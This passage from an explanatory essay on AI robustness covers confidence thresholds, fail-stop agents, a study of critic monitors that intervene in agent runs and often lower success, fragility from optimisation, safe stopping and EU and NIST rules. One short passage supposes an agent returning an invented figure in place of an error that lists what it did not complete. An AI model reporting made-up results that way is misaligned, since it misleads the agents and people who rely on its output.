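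A confidence threshold works only if the system's confidence is accurate, and stress can make it less so. Dymond describes checking the error rate among answers to which a model assigns 99% certainty. If that rate rises from 1% to 20% as images get noisier, the threshold will let through many errors it was supposed to stop. Testers should therefore measure both confidence and accuracy at every level of stress.

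Handing a task to a person works only if someone is free to take it. A faulty tool could make many agents ask for help at once, as Waymo's cars did during the San Francisco power cut. A safe handover therefore needs a default action for the agent to take until someone replies.

A fail-stop component halts when it detects an error and makes the halt visible to the rest of the system. For an agent, this means returning an error that lists which parts of the task it completed and which it didn't. A second agent that receives this error can look for another source. If the first agent had returned an invented figure instead, the second would have treated it as a fact.

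### Why predicting failure did not prevent it

When an agent seems likely to fail, a monitor could try to steer it back on course instead of stopping it. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, the critic, to predict from an agent's steps whether a run would fail. On question-answering and assistant tasks it had not seen in training, the critic scored 0.94, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

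When the critic predicted failure, the surrounding software either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or kept the action and added a warning. The researchers tried both methods with and without a correction for the critic's overconfidence. The table compares success without intervention to success with the best of these four versions.

| Model behind the agent | HotPotQA, factual questions | GAIA, assistant tasks | ALFWorld, simulated household tasks |
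|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.0% → 54.7% | 18.9% → 14.5% | 5.8% → 8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% → 70.3% | 34.4% → 31.1% | 14.7% → 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% → 38.0% | 46.7% → 16.7% | 16.1% → 16.6% |

An intervention can rescue a run that would have failed, but it can also disrupt one that would have succeeded. Let $p$ be the share of runs that fail without intervention, $r$ the share of those that intervention rescues, and $d$ the share of successful runs that it disrupts. The success rate then changes by

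$$pr-(1-p)d,$$

so intervention helps only if $p>d/(r+d)$.

In a 50-task pilot on ALFWorld, $r$ was about 12% and $d$ about 56%, which puts the threshold failure rate at 82%. The agent failed 89% of the time, so intervention should have raised its success rate by about 4.5 percentage points. The best version of the intervention raised it by 4.7 points in the pilot and 2.8 in the full test. If the same $r$ and $d$ applied to an agent that fails only 40% of the time, intervention would lower its success rate by 29 points.

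Nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent often already had the right answer. One agent correctly answered that a variety show was created in 1974, but after three interventions it searched at length and answered 2004. MiniMax-M2.1 often ran out of steps, and the share of HotPotQA runs with no answer rose from 3% to 46%.

A more accurate critic would not help much. In one test on HotPotQA, Qwen3-8B succeeded 51% of the time with the critic and 49% with random interventions at the same rate, so most of the damage came from the interruption itself. Even if the critic had intervened only in runs that were going to fail, success would have risen by only 4 to 8 percentage points. Running each task twice and having a perfect judge pick the better result would have added 7 to 11 points, but with twice the compute.

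The formula is arithmetic, so it always holds for the tasks used to measure $r$ and $d$. Its usefulness depends on whether rates from a pilot carry over to later tasks, which the study tested only within ALFWorld. Some of the published rates are also doubtful. For MiniMax-M2.1, the paper reports 61 rescued and 62 disrupted runs on HotPotQA and GAIA combined. These would almost cancel out, yet success fell by 26 and 30 points on the two benchmarks. The measured success rates are therefore firmer evidence than these counts.

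The interventions were also crude. A correction that named the actual mistake might disrupt fewer runs, but more detail doesn't always help. MiniMax-M2.1 did even worse on HotPotQA, with 25% success, when the agent's own model wrote a longer explanation. Anyone adding a monitor should first run a pilot with and without it.

### What robustness costs

Protecting a system against one kind of stress often lowers its normal performance or creates a weakness elsewhere. For example, dropout made Senysh and Bychkov's network more tolerant of missing neurons but less accurate when intact.

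The order of a system's components can also affect its performance. Bush and colleagues simulated two components in a row, with the second working on the first's output. They kept one component's brittleness at 0.5, varied the other's from 0 to 1, and then swapped the two. The system performed best when the more brittle component came last because, they explain, it had less chance to affect the others.

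The result only weakly supports a general rule. In the formula for average performance, each component multiplies its input by a factor that depends only on that component, so swapping two components would not change the average. The effect in the simulation must come from something the formula leaves out, or from chance.

Bush and colleagues also give the opposite advice for communication networks. A data packet that is going to fail should fail early, because a failure near the destination wastes the work of carrying it there. The best order therefore depends on what happens after a failure. A brittle component does less damage at the end if its poor output would otherwise pass to later components, but when a failure means starting again, the step most likely to fail should come first. For example, an agent that needs permission to change a database should check that it has permission before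 it spends an hour preparing the change.

In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Carlson and Doyle argue that optimised systems have hidden fragility, and illustrate this with a model forest on a 32 by 32 grid. A spark lands somewhere on the grid and burns any tree it hits, along with every tree connected to it. The yield is the average share of the grid that still has trees after the fire.

A planner who knows where sparks usually land can put many firebreaks there and few elsewhere, leaving small patches of trees where sparks are common and large ones where they are rare. The forest's yield can then exceed 0.9, well above what random planting achieves. But a single tree in a firebreak can let the fire through, and if sparks start to land evenly across the forest, they will often hit the large unprotected patches. Random planting does not depend in this way on where sparks land.

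A more cautious design may reduce average performance only slightly. In *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002) changed the planner's goal so that very large fires counted more heavily. In a model forest of 128 by 128 squares, the average yield fell from 0.904 to 0.900 with moderate caution and to 0.888 with strong caution, while very large fires became much rarer. They expected this design to be less affected by gaps in firebreaks and changes in where sparks land, but they did not test that, and they note that caution could reduce yield more in other models.

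An AI system's test suite corresponds to the record of past sparks in the forest model. A team that tunes an agent until it passes every test with timeouts and refused calls may learn nothing about how it handles wrong values. *The Paradox of Highly Optimized Tolerance* (2025) suggests that training on human feedback pushes language models into a similarly tuned state, but the essay offers no measurements. The forest model shows how tuning can create fragility, but it doesn't show how often this happens in AI systems. Testers can look for such fragility by holding back some kinds of stress during development and using them only in the final test.

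### When a sudden stop is safer

Stopping is safer than continuing badly if the system can reach a safe state and continued work could do serious harm. An agent that pays invoices should stop when its supplier database returns inconsistent account numbers, because a late payment is easier to fix than one to the wrong account. The case for stopping is stronger if nobody would notice the errors, or if retrying would add to an overload.

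A driverless car on a motorway can't make itself safe by switching off, so it needs enough working equipment to steer and brake until it has left the traffic. A hospital's backup power should also keep running at reduced output, since some power is much better than none.

Many tasks are safe to stop at some moments and not at others. Suppose an agent is moving a traveller to a new flight. Before it cancels the old booking, it can stop without harm. If it stops after cancelling but before booking the new flight, the traveller has no seat. The designer can reduce this risk by having the agent reserve the new seat first. The system can also roll back to an earlier safe state, but some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

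The choice can also change with the level of stress. A system might be designed to give full answers under light stress, coarse ones under moderate stress and none once its error rate passes a limit. The operator loses some poor answers that might still have been useful, but knows that any answer the system gives meets a minimum standard.

### What the EU AI Act and NIST ask for

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. Article 15 lists technical redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans, as one way to achieve this. Under Article 14, the people who oversee such a system must be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure. The provider's instructions must also state the system's expected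 accuracy and robustness, and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect them.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework describes a resilient system as one that can withstand unexpected events or changes and that degrades safely and gracefully when necessary. It recommends that organisations show that a system can fail safely, particularly beyond the limits of its knowledge, and that they assign responsibility for switching off a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use.

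Neither document sets a general failure threshold or requires a performance curve. A provider could satisfy much of the wording with a backup plan and a stop button without measuring the stress at which the system fails. The Act's rule on instructions comes closest to requiring that measurement, because providers must explain what affects accuracy, and a curve for each foreseeable stress would be the clearest way to do so.
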